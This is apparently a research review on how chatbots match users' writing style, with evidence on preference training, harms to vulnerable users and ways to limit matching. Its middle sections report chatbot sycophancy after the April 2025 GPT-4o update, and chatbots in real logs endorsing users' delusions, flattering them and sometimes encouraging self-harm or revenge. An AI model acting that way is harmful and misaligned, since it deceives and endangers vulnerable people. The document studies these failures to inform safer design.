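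Users changed more gradually. Their similarity to GPT-4o grew by about 0.004 per turn, and all of the growth came from two kinds of pronoun, forms of "I" and forms of "you". Over nine turns that adds up to a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation for "you" and less for "I". Similarity increased in only 50.2 percent of the conversations.

Chen and colleagues suggest that users may be changing how they present themselves. Part of the drift has a more ordinary explanation. People on the telephone also say "I" less as a conversation goes on, and GPT-4o seldom uses "I", so users who talk less about themselves will come to resemble it whether or not they are adapting to it. The drift was strongest in conversations that fit none of the study's topic categories and absent in those about coding.

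Blevins also looked for trends and found no consistent pattern. The 32 trends covered both speakers, two kinds of word and eight languages. Ten were statistically significant, and they went in both directions. As Blevins points out, this doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because a user who follows the assistant to the same small degree in every turn could still grow more like it over time.

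In *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, Chang and Wang analyze 1,500 conversations between various models and people born in many countries. They report that users and models converged over time in 58 of 98 categories of words and diverged in 40. But they count a category as diverging if similarity rose less than the average across all categories, so similarity may have risen in some of those 40 too. Grammatical categories, such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, were more common among the 58 that converged.

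Chang and Wang also tested whether matching varied with six measures of national culture. It varied with only one: users and models were more alike in their use of words such as "need" and "must" when the users came from countries with a greater acceptance of hierarchy.

Blevins's claim that people treat ChatGPT like another person may not extend beyond the features she measured. In *Human Alignment*, Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had people play a game in which two partners try to arrive at the same word. Players changed their strategy when their partner was a language model, even if nobody had told them it was one.

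### Grammar and mood

There is little sign of over-convergence in grammar. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra and colleagues gave GPT-4o 17 characters, each with its own way of writing, and had them talk in pairs about what makes a day good. In the 124 usable conversations, the odds of finding a grammar rule in the partner's earlier lines were about 22 percent higher than in an unrelated conversation. The figure for people on the telephone was about 26 percent, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

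Kandra and colleagues then ran one pair of characters through about 500 more conversations and found that their grammar became steadily more alike, with the biggest change near the beginning. This seems to conflict with GPT-4o levelling off after its first reply to real users. But both speakers here were GPT-4o, so as a conversation grew longer, each might have followed its character instructions less closely and drifted back to their shared usual style. This objection applies less to the comparison with unrelated conversations.

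Convergence in sentence complexity doesn't distinguish assistants from people either. On Wang and colleagues' main measure, the gap between user and model narrowed in 41 percent of 7,850 English chats, compared with 47 percent when the researchers shuffled the turns. The result was similar in everyday video conversations between people.

In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026), 87 people each wrote a story with one of four models, taking ten turns apiece. The models' turns followed the emotional tone of the person's previous turn about two and a half times as strongly as people's turns followed the models' (0.232 against 0.091). Both sides averaged fewer than 30 words per turn, so length can't explain the difference.

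The models were also slightly more cheerful than the people throughout, so their tone didn't come entirely from the text they were continuing. A co-author continuing a funeral scene has good reason to keep it sad, but an assistant can respond to a user's fear without sounding afraid. The study therefore shows that models readily continue a mood, but not how they would answer someone who was actually upset.

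### Whether preference training is to blame

If preference training causes over-convergence by rewarding answers that sound like the raters, models should match more after this training than before it.

Blevins and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Developers had trained the instruction-tuned versions further to act as assistants. The table shows the average across the eight models for each version.

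| Measure | Conversations | People | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM, function words | Learners' dialogues | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| | Film scripts | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | Radio interviews | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Words repeated from the previous turn | Learners' dialogues | 24% | 33% | 27% |
| | Film scripts | 24% | 34% | 30% |
| | Radio interviews | 41% | 50% | 37% |
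| Overlap in proper nouns | Learners' dialogues | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| | Film scripts | 2.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| | Radio interviews | 25.8% | 12.1% | 20.3% |

Mostly the tuned models matched less. The pretrained models repeated significantly more words than people did in all 24 comparisons. The tuned models did so in 14, repeated significantly fewer in seven, and were about level with people in three. (The paper also compares the length of replies with the length of the previous turn, but it gives identical scores for film scripts and radio interviews for all sixteen models, presumably by mistake, so those figures are best ignored.)

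The exception is proper nouns, which the tuned models repeated about three times as often as people did in the learners' dialogues and film scripts. A plausible reason is that assistants learn to make clear what they are talking about, so a tuned model writes "Paris is lovely in spring" where a friend would say "it's lovely in spring". This repetition would then have more to do with being explicit than with sounding like the user.

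These results fit the idea that pretraining creates the tendency to match and that later training partly replaces it with the assistant's own voice. Durandard and colleagues similarly suspect that larger models did not match more than smaller ones because large instruction-tuned models have a stronger style of their own and are less flexible.

But the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that preference training increases matching, because instruction tuning usually involves more than one step. OpenAI, for example, first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses ratings. The examples might greatly reduce matching and the ratings might restore some of it. Comparing the model before and after both steps would show only the net decrease.

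The LSM figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how similar a model's style is to the user's, not whether the model adjusts to the user. The largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 percent of its replies. The extra conjunctions lower its score even if it responds to every change in the user's style. The result may also differ for other features of language. Eberstadt compared a different set of models and found more overlap in sentence structure after instruction tuning. Neither study counted slang or emoji.

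A better test would take one model just before and just after preference training, have both versions answer the same messages, and measure each layer separately. It would also help to know which styles raters prefer. Chevi and colleagues found that different groups favoured different styles, but this doesn't show that each person favours their own.

Whether training rewards matching also depends on who rates the replies. When raters judge replies to messages that other people wrote, a reply that matches the writer's style will match the rater's only by chance. Those ratings would mostly reward whatever style raters like in general, and the model would learn one popular voice. When users rate replies to their own messages, for instance with a thumbs-up, the writer and the rater are the same person. So if people prefer their own style, preference training would be most likely to reward matching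 when it uses feedback from users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added this kind of feedback to its training shortly before ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users said. The praise followed an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and started to restore the previous model the next day.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) examines two leaked prompts, the old one and its replacement. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new prompt dropped this and instructed the model to be warm but honest, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

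OpenAI confirmed that an instruction to match users' style did not cause ChatGPT's flattery. Willison first presented the instruction as part of the prompt that caused the problem, but later added a correction. Other people had also noticed that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the old model. Even if it reduced the flattery, that wouldn't be evidence against matching, because OpenAI had added a ban on flattery at the same time.

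In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It soon published a fuller account, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes that each looked harmless, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have increased sycophancy in some cases.

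OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

So the episode is fairly good evidence that training on users' ratings can make a model more agreeable, but not that it makes a model copy its users' writing. OpenAI was explaining flattery and agreement, and GPT-4o could have become more flattering without changing its style. The episode also doesn't show that matching is harmless, since the old instruction might have made the flattery more appealing without causing it.

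It isn't clear how much an instruction like this changes. When Durandard and colleagues explained the LSM formula to a small Llama 3 model and asked it to score as high as it could, its average rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. A model can presumably copy a user's slang or emoji much more easily than it can adjust its rate of prepositions, so the "vibe" instruction may have visibly changed the model's writing with little effect on its LSM score.

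### The age of the models

Nearly all of these measurements are of models that developers have since replaced. Blevins studied conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o from 2024, and about half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna, a small open model from 2023. The newest models in any of the studies are GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and Fundal and Bizzoni tested them only on writing stories.

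It is hard to predict from this how a 2026 assistant behaves. Models still go through pretraining, so they probably still tend to match the user's style. But developers have changed how they train assistants and have rewritten their instructions about tone several times, and either could have strengthened or weakened this tendency. A model's size is not enough to predict it either, since Blevins and colleagues found that larger models converged only slightly less than smaller ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

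## Which users a limit would protect and which it would harm

Matching seems most likely to do harm when the user's way of writing is part of the problem, or when the user depends on the assistant for company. A diagnosis is a poor guide to who would benefit from a limit. An assistant can safely match the style of someone with bipolar disorder who asks for a soup recipe, but a man with no diagnosis who hasn't slept for three days and is writing in capitals about his plan to save the world might be better off with a reply that doesn't copy him.

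A limit based on diagnosis would also miss many people. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm that people linked to chatbots. Of the 95 people who reported on themselves, 43 mentioned no psychiatric diagnosis and only eight mentioned a psychotic disorder.

### When the user's language carries the problem

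Suppose a woman believes that her neighbours are sending her messages through the electricity meter, and she calls this "the signal". If an assistant asks "When did the signal start?", it adopts a word that implies the signal is real, so a conceptual pact here would mean going along with the delusion. The assistant could instead ask when she began to feel that the meter was sending messages, which would show that it has understood her without accepting the belief.

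An assistant can safely match this user's punctuation, but matching her vocabulary is risky. Although a cap that restricts emoji and slang but leaves vocabulary alone suits most people, for her it would restrict harmless matching and allow the risky kind.

When a user feels hopeless, the danger lies more in tone. If the user writes "nothing works. nothing ever will" and the assistant replies "yeah. some days nothing does", it matches the user's short, absolute sentences but also partly agrees that nothing works.

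A manic user may write fast and at length, jumping between ideas. An assistant that matched the length, capitals and exclamation marks of his messages could add to his excitement even while telling him to get some sleep. This is the clearest case in which style alone might do harm, because the advice itself could be sound.

*Speaking to No One* (2026) makes a related argument about isolated or emotionally vulnerable people. It holds that chatbots fit their output to a user's expectations and emotional tone, so the conversation rarely challenges the user's story. That is plausible, but expectations and tone differ, and most of the evidence from real cases concerns the story.

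### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages using 28 codes, including one for the chatbot claiming to be sentient.

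In 36 percent of their messages, the chatbots summarised what the user had said, and in 37.5 percent they claimed that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. They often did both, rephrasing and extending a thought and then telling the user how important it was.

Rephrasing looks a little like convergence, but the codes record what the chatbots said, not how closely their style matched the user's. A chatbot can restate a user's idea in its own polished prose. One of them praised "the architectural shift you've just articulated", which sounds more like a consultant's pitch than like someone copying a friend. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly describes sycophantic models as mirroring the user's view of the world in a confident, authoritative style, whether or not they are right. If these chatbots wrote that way, limiting style matching would have done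 little for these users, who may have found their own ideas more convincing in an expert's voice.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, some of the same researchers examined how delusions persisted in the logs of these 19 people. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each side's earlier messages raised the odds of another message endorsing one. The effects below are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.7 means the odds double.

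| Influence | Effect at first | Turns until half of it is gone | Average effect over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues found that the user's influence on the chatbot, which they call "belief mirroring", was very strong but faded almost at once. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again, whereas the user's earlier messages raised those odds by about a quarter.

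An assistant can keep the same calm voice throughout a conversation while repeating a false claim it accepted an hour earlier, so a steady assistant isn't necessarily safe. Developers who train a model to be consistent would need to check that it can still retract a claim.

The estimates come from observation because an experiment that deliberately fed people's delusions would be unethical. If a conversation stays on one delusion for a while, both sides will produce many delusional messages in a row, so some of the chatbot's apparent influence on its own later messages may come from the topic. The 19 people were also severe cases who had chosen to share their logs.

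Morrin and colleagues had a larger but less detailed sample of 185 reports, which a support group had collected through an online form. About half came from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Nobody verified the reports, and people who had come to no harm had no reason to fill in the form, so the figures can't show how common such cases are or whether chatbots caused them. Relatives and friends were not asked how the chatbot wrote.

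There is fairly direct evidence that chatbots endorse and embellish the beliefs of people with delusions. The idea that copying these users' style makes things worse is still a guess, though a reasonable one when the copied word assumes the belief is true.

### Answering distress without echoing it

An assistant can acknowledge a feeling without sharing it. Moore and colleagues, whose team included a psychiatrist, write that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of suicide or violence and understanding the feelings behind them. Indulging the fantasy, however, may make things worse. Mehta and colleagues cite work on psychotherapy for delusions which suggests that telling people they are wrong often doesn't help either. An assistant can instead ask something like the question put to the woman with the electricity meter, which takes her experience seriously and leaves the explanation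 open.

The same idea can apply to pace. The therapists mentioned earlier slowed down when their patients sped up. An assistant that does the same might serve a manic user better, though those patients were not necessarily manic.

The chatbots in the logs were better at acknowledging feelings than at the rest. Moore and colleagues checked by hand the messages in which users talked about suicide or self-harm, and found 69. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66 percent of cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56 percent. In about 10 percent they encouraged or facilitated it. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they acknowledged the feelings in 60 percent of cases and discouraged violence in 17 percent. (The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 and 33 percent.)

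In one case, a user threatened employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot replied in more theatrical language than his and suggested that he try to bring her back first and then take revenge. A limit that kept the chatbot from being more intense than the user would have toned down its language but left the suggestion in place.

A cap on emotional intensity could still help people in distress, as long as it does not make the assistant cold. Kadambi's experiment suggests that such a cap would not reduce trust much, but most participants were young adults, and someone in despair may react differently.

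### Users who depend on an assistant for company

Matching might make an assistant feel to a lonely user like a friend of the same age and background, giving the user another reason to talk to it instead of to people. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in Morrin's reports, at 20 percent, and 57 percent of the reports mentioned social isolation. The reports can't show whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first.

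Companion apps follow their users' moods. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each turn from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. For every 0.10 increase in a user's joy score, the joy score of the chatbot's next turn rose by about 0.03. The increase was 0.02 for sadness and 0.01 for anger and fear.

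These companion chatbots matched their users' mood but not their slang. Typical user words were "ok", "bro" and "wtf", while typical chatbot words were "smile", "love" and "smirk". A cap on slang would therefore hardly have changed how the chatbots wrote.

The data from Chu and colleagues don't support their claim that the chatbots amplified users' emotions. They measured how much angrier a chatbot's reply to a burst of anger was than that chatbot's average, but a reply can be angrier than usual and still much calmer than the user. The increases were small, which suggests that the chatbots mirrored users' emotions only weakly. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than their users and more joy.

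More worryingly, Chu and colleagues estimate that the chatbots played along with 60 to 70 percent of users' strongly sexual or violent messages and seldom refused. But a language model classified these replies, and its labels matched those of human judges only 61 percent of the time. The screenshots are also short, with a median of five turns, and people tend to post the shocking ones.

A companion can also keep people talking without matching how they write. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), simulated users with a wide range of emotions talked to Replika, which mostly responded with curiosity and care. Kind, curious questions encourage users to say more, and for someone who is spending too many hours with a companion, they may prolong conversations more than copying the user's slang does.

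Affection may also encourage dependence. In Moore's logs, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. People who were already attached may simply have written both more romantic messages and longer conversations. Still, a developer worried about dependence would do better to limit a chatbot's romantic messages before limiting how closely it matches the user's sentence length.

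The best examples of copied style come from people who were not in crisis. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week, collecting diaries and 75 chat transcripts and interviewing everyone. In ten people's transcripts, the assistant adopted words or a manner that the user liked, including "mate" and "brother". When one participant, Syrl, opened a message with "lol thank you" in brackets, the assistant opened its reply with a bracketed "LOL".

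Some of these users had asked for a change of style. One told the assistant to be more conversational and then to write less, and it did both. The ten cases therefore include both style changes that users requested and matching that the assistant did unprompted, and a limit that users could lift would affect only some of them. One participant disliked the result, saying that ChatGPT's attempts at casual language felt like "your dad trying to use Gen Z slang".

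The assistant echoed Syrl's "lol" and, in the same conversation, told Syrl "A THOUSAND TIMES YES". Syrl later described coming to see the AI as a friend, perhaps a best friend. One person's account is limited evidence, but it shows why matching, agreement and attachment are hard to separate in real use.

Volpato and colleagues suggest that shaping an assistant to a user's taste can produce a familiarity that feels like trust, without the user considering whether the assistant deserves it. But participants in their study also said that personalised help was one of their main reasons for using AI, and most reported feeling better during or after their chats, so a strict limit might have deprived them of some benefit. The study excluded people taking mental health medication, so its findings may not apply to some of the users a limit is meant to protect.

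### When users become more like the assistant

An assistant that keeps the same voice with every user may also pose a risk to people who talk to it about themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 Americans chat with GPT-4o for about nine minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Before and after the chat, participants rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers measured GPT-4o's personality by averaging its answers to the same questionnaire over 100 runs.

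Among people who discussed personal topics, the average gap between their self-rating and the chatbot's shrank from about 21 percentage points per trait to 19. The change in the other group was about half as large and not statistically significant. People in the personal group also became slightly more like each other, and 72 percent of them said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

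An assistant that has the same personality with everyone could make its users slightly more alike. An assistant that matched each user might avoid that, but it might also confirm users' existing views of themselves, which would be bad for someone who feels worthless or believes he has been chosen to save the world. Li and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of assistant.

The change was small, and Li and colleagues regard it as a short-term shift. It may also reflect users' moods. A pleasant chat about your dreams can put you in a good mood and lead you to rate yourself as more cheerful and charming, and GPT-4o presumably rated itself favorably too. A comparison group that had a pleasant conversation with a person, or no conversation, would have helped test this explanation. The result is a reason to monitor the effects of a steady voice, but not a strong reason to avoid one.

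### Speakers of minority dialects

A limit would keep an assistant writing in standard English, its default, even with users who speak a minority dialect. The best evidence suggests that many of these users would prefer that, so a limit may hurt them less than it might seem to.

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, compared an AI agent that used standard American English with one that used the participant's own dialect or slang. The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which LGBTQ+ people use and which borrows heavily from African American English. They watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept an agent's suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

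The researchers had expected people to prefer the agent that talked like them, and to trust it and rely on it more. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | More from the standard agent (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher for the standard agent (0.19) | No significant difference |
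| Satisfaction | Higher with the standard agent (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with the standard agent (0.21) | Lower with the standard agent (0.25) |
| Feeling of a social presence | No significant difference | Stronger with the slang agent (0.23) |
| Overall preference | For the standard agent (0.44) | No significant difference |

The comments help explain the split. Some speakers of African American English found the dialect agent relatable, and one said its answers were more like "me talking". Others thought it sounded like a joke, or disliked the idea of non-Black people programming an AI to talk that way. Queer slang speakers were often delighted ("I enjoy being called diva!"), but some felt mocked, and one pointed out that nobody uses the slang that constantly. Several people in both groups felt standard English suited the task.

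Speakers of African American English trusted the agent less when it used their dialect and accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions, which counts against the simple version of the argument about unearned trust. For these users, the main reason to limit dialect matching is that it can be insulting.

However, the agents did not match how participants wrote. GPT-4 had written the phrases in advance, and participants got the dialect because of who they were and what they said they spoke, not because they had just used it. An assistant that picked up one or two words from a user's message might cause less offence. The analysis also covered only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect as intended, so a subtler imitation might produce different results. And people expect formal language in a task like a quiz about videos, while someone looking for comfort after a breakup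 might want something else.

Some people may have preferred standard English because they had learned to look down on the dialect, even if they speak it themselves. One participant said the dialect agent sounded as if it didn't know how to speak "proper English". A developer can respect this preference without treating it as proof that standard English is better.

The email assistant that Chen, Dutt and colleagues tested answered dialect speakers less accurately. A limit on writing in dialect should not excuse this, because an assistant can understand a dialect without writing in it.

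### Second-language writers, children and people who struggle to read

Someone who writes "I have receive letter from landlord, must I go out?" needs a reply in short, correct sentences that explains any legal term the letter is likely to contain. Copying the user's mistakes would be insulting and would teach them bad grammar. A reply full of words like "notwithstanding" would be no better.

This accommodation is meant to help the user understand, and it need not bring the assistant's style closer to the user's. But a careless limit, such as a cap based on a similarity score, could still prevent it. Short, plain replies resemble short, plain messages, so the cap might push the assistant toward longer and more complicated prose for these users. Length matters a lot for people who read slowly. In Volpato's transcripts, the assistants' messages averaged 266 words and the users' 38, and one participant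 found the amount of information overwhelming.

Copying a user's level of writing can also go wrong because many people read a second language much better than they write it. An engineer who misuses "a" and "the" may want a full technical answer and could find a childish one patronizing. People with low literacy may likewise know a lot about the subject they ask about, and an assistant can use simple sentences without simplifying the facts.

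Children need plain language too, but the worry about companionship also applies to them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship, and 13 of Morrin's 185 reports concerned someone under 18. An assistant can explain fractions to a nine-year-old in words she knows. If it also adopts her jokes, her emoji and her way of talking about her best friend, she may find it harder to remember that it is an AI. It makes sense for an assistant to adapt the difficulty of its language freely for a child, but to limit how much it talks like a friend.

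### Telling these users apart

An assistant that treated these users differently would first have to recognise them, usually from their writing alone, and many of the signs are ambiguous. Missing apostrophes could mean low literacy, a second language, or hurried typing. Because queer slang borrows from African American English, an assistant could easily misidentify the writer.

Delusions may seem easier to spot. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained software to distinguish posts in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations from posts in forums about subjects such as cooking and engineering. In a test on new posts, it flagged 88 percent of those from the first group, and 94 percent of the posts it flagged came from that group. Part of this success is probably due to topic, since posts about hearing voices differ from posts about cooking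 in many ways. The software's scores for turns in conversations agreed with human ratings 76 percent of the time.

Even the better figures would produce mostly false alarms in general use. They imply that the software wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the ordinary posts, if the test contained equal numbers of both kinds. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has delusions and that the same rates apply to users. Among 100,000 users, the software would correctly flag 88 of the 100 with delusions and wrongly flag about 5,600 others, so only about one flagged user in 65 would have delusions.

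Labels for real chats also contain many errors. Most human raters disagreed with Mehta's software on about a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional. In Moore's study, researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that the software flagged for violent thoughts. Fiction and role-play are especially hard to label. An assistant can't simply ignore role-play, because some of the delusional conversations seem to have started that way.

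The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. If it only stops copying a novelist's capital letters and describes her hero's visions in neutral terms, she may hardly notice. She will notice if it breaks off to recommend a crisis line, and she could lose her work if the company restricts her account. Mehta and colleagues warn that automatic labels could stigmatise people and lead to more surveillance, and that religious, figurative and joking statements are easy to misread. Those errors could most affect groups whose ways of talking are rare in the data. Shimgekar and colleagues add that a score for delusional language is close to being health information, and that someone could use it to target vulnerable people with advertising.

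Failing to identify a user who needs help can do far more harm. To test what an imperfect signal might achieve, Shimgekar and colleagues had a language model imitate Reddit users, based on their old posts, in conversations with three other models. When it imitated users from forums about paranoia and similar experiences, delusional language increased over 34 turns. It decreased when the researchers gave the three models the user's current score for delusional language before each reply. The models became more cautious about confirming beliefs and asked more neutral questions, so the improvement came at least partly from a change in what they endorsed. A simulated user may also calm down more readily than a real one, because it is a language model continuing the conversation it has been given.

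An assistant can avoid guessing which dialect a user wants by answering in standard English until the user asks for something else. It does have to guess how well the user reads, and answering too simply is the safer mistake. A lawyer who gets too simple an answer can easily ask for more detail, while someone who couldn't follow the first answer may not know what to ask.

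## How a limit could be built and tested

A developer should first decide which aspects of language the limit will cover, because the same technique can suppress a helpful shared word as easily as a harmful one.

### Which layers to limit

The division in this table is a proposal. It follows from evidence about separate layers, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Layer | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
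| Shared terms, such as "heart attack" | Leave free | A new name makes users wonder whether the meaning has changed |
| Reading level | Leave free | Users have to be able to follow the answer |
| Language | Leave free | Someone who writes in Polish usually wants an answer in Polish |
| Requested format | Leave free | Users know why the assistant is using it |
| Emotional intensity | Hold back | Echoing panic or elation implies that the situation deserves it |
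| Private vocabulary for contested beliefs, such as "the signal" | Hold back | Using the word can imply that the belief is true |
| Intimacy, such as pet names and claims of friendship | Hold back | It may encourage dependence without improving the answer |

Some users will ask for things the proposal restricts. A developer could let the assistant use pet names when an adult asks for them. But a user who asks the assistant to treat "the signal" as real is asking it to accept a claim, so a limit on agreement should cover that request.

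The table omits slang, emoji, punctuation and dialect because the evidence about them is too weak. A cap on dialect might not change much anyway. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent five deployed chatbots the same requests in standard English and in other varieties. On their scale, 0 means the user's variety made no difference to the replies and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. No chatbot scored above 0.01 for African American English, but scores for Nigerian Pidgin ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. The requests were artificial rewrites, so real messages might get different results.

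### A written rule

The easiest limit to build is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "Use the user's terms where they are clear, but keep your own punctuation and emotional level unless asked to change them." A developer can add it in minutes, and a user can override it by asking. The main problem is that models can apply the rule too broadly. An assistant told to keep its own style might answer a nine-year-old in businesslike prose.

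A written rule can also lose its effect over a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. A rule against matching may be especially prone to this, since the user's messages keep adding examples of the style the model is supposed not to copy.

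In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured this kind of drift in three models. Each model answered 100 scripted conversations of 100 user messages each, with a prompt to be helpful but distant and impersonal. Another model rated the replies for empathy and human-likeness on seven-point scales. Early in the conversations, the prompted replies were 2.6 to 3.0 points away from the model's normal style. Later the gap was 2.0 to 2.5 points, so the prompt had lost 15 to 28 percent of its effect. The drift was about twice as large in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

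So the rule remained mostly effective, but it weakened most where a developer would want it to hold. The scripts did not change in response to the replies, and a real user who kept joking or complained about the tone might weaken the rule's effect faster. Developers could repeat the rule during the conversation, though this would give the model some extra text to process.

### A ceiling for each feature

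A cap at the human rate could apply to each feature separately. Software could draft several replies, count the emoji, slang and capitals in each, and discard the drafts that go over the limit. This takes more computing, and the best answer may be among the discarded drafts.

Blevins found that users match ChatGPT's writing about as much as people match each other's, so a developer could also cap the assistant's matching at the rate at which users match the assistant. Both sides would be discussing the same topics, but the developer would still have to correct for the assistant's longer messages.

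The rate at which an assistant follows a user's writing can be measured only over many exchanges, so the software would need to keep a running total. An assistant that reached its ceiling might then suddenly drop all emoji halfway through a conversation. A ceiling on function words could do more damage, so ceilings suit emoji and slang better than grammar. If a user asks "So I shouldn't take ibuprofen with this?", a safe answer may well need the word "not", and among function words, ChatGPT followed its users most on negations.

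### Preference data with equal content

Developers can also build the limit into preference training, using pairs of answers that give the same advice but differ in how closely they match the user's writing. Letting raters choose the answer they like could increase matching, so the developer has to tell them which to prefer or label the pairs by rule.

Kou and colleagues built pairs like this by rule. Their aim was to make a model match dialect more, but they also wanted to prevent it from overdoing this. For each request they made three versions of the same reply: one in standard English, one with about as many dialect features as the user's message, and one with dialect features in every sentence. They then trained a small open model on three preferences:

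1. For a dialect speaker, the matched reply is better than the standard one.
2. For a dialect speaker, the matched reply is better than the exaggerated one.
3. For someone who writes standard English, the standard reply is better than the exaggerated one.

A model trained only to prefer dialect replies used Singlish features at 2.6 times the user's rate, and used dialect even with people who wrote standard English. A model trained on all three preferences used Singlish features at 0.8 times the user's rate, and almost never used dialect in reply to standard English. The training did not measurably reduce the model's ability to follow instructions.

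A developer who wanted a limit could keep the second and third preferences and reverse the first for features that the assistant should not copy. Kou and colleagues' results suggest that this would be hard to calibrate. Their model failed three of the five criteria they had set in advance. For instance, it still used some dialect when users asked for standard English. The same method had very little effect on a larger model. In a related experiment, adding up to 20,000 one-sided pairs had no effect, and matching rose only at 60,000 pairs, a third of the training data.

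Training can also treat groups differently in ways that aren't obvious from the replies. Kou and colleagues examined ten families of open models. In all ten, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, even though the finished models answered nearly everyone in standard English. They acknowledge that this preference may have more to do with the difference between spelling and grammar than with the prestige of the dialects.

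### Changing word choices as the model writes

Durandard and colleagues raised language style matching (LSM) scores without retraining the model, using a method they call logit-constrained generation. A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next word or piece of a word before converting the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the odds of that piece by about 2.7. The method works as follows:

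1. Count how often the user's message uses each of eight kinds of function word. These rates are the targets.
2. Before each new piece of the reply, count how often the reply has used each kind so far.
3. For each kind, calculate the gap: gap = (target − rate so far) ÷ (target + rate so far).
4. Turn the gap into an adjustment: adjustment = 30 × tanh(2.65 × gap). The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1, so the adjustment stays between −30 and 30.
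5. Add the adjustment to the logit of every piece that belongs to that kind of word, let the model choose the next piece, and return to step 2.

The method strongly corrects even modest gaps between the user's message and the reply. Suppose pronouns make up 10 percent of the user's message. If they make up 9.5 percent of the reply so far, the adjustment is about 2, which makes pronouns nearly eight times as likely relative to words the method leaves alone. If they make up 8 percent, the adjustment is 8.6, which makes them more than 5,000 times as likely.

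In a test on 300 prompts, the method raised a small Llama model's average language style matching (LSM) score from 0.64 to 0.71. Durandard and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how predictable the text was to another language model, where a lower score means more predictable text. The average stayed at 20.1, but it rose from 8.5 to 14.9 on one of the three sets of prompts, so the writing may have suffered on that set. Fluency is also weak evidence that the answers were still correct.

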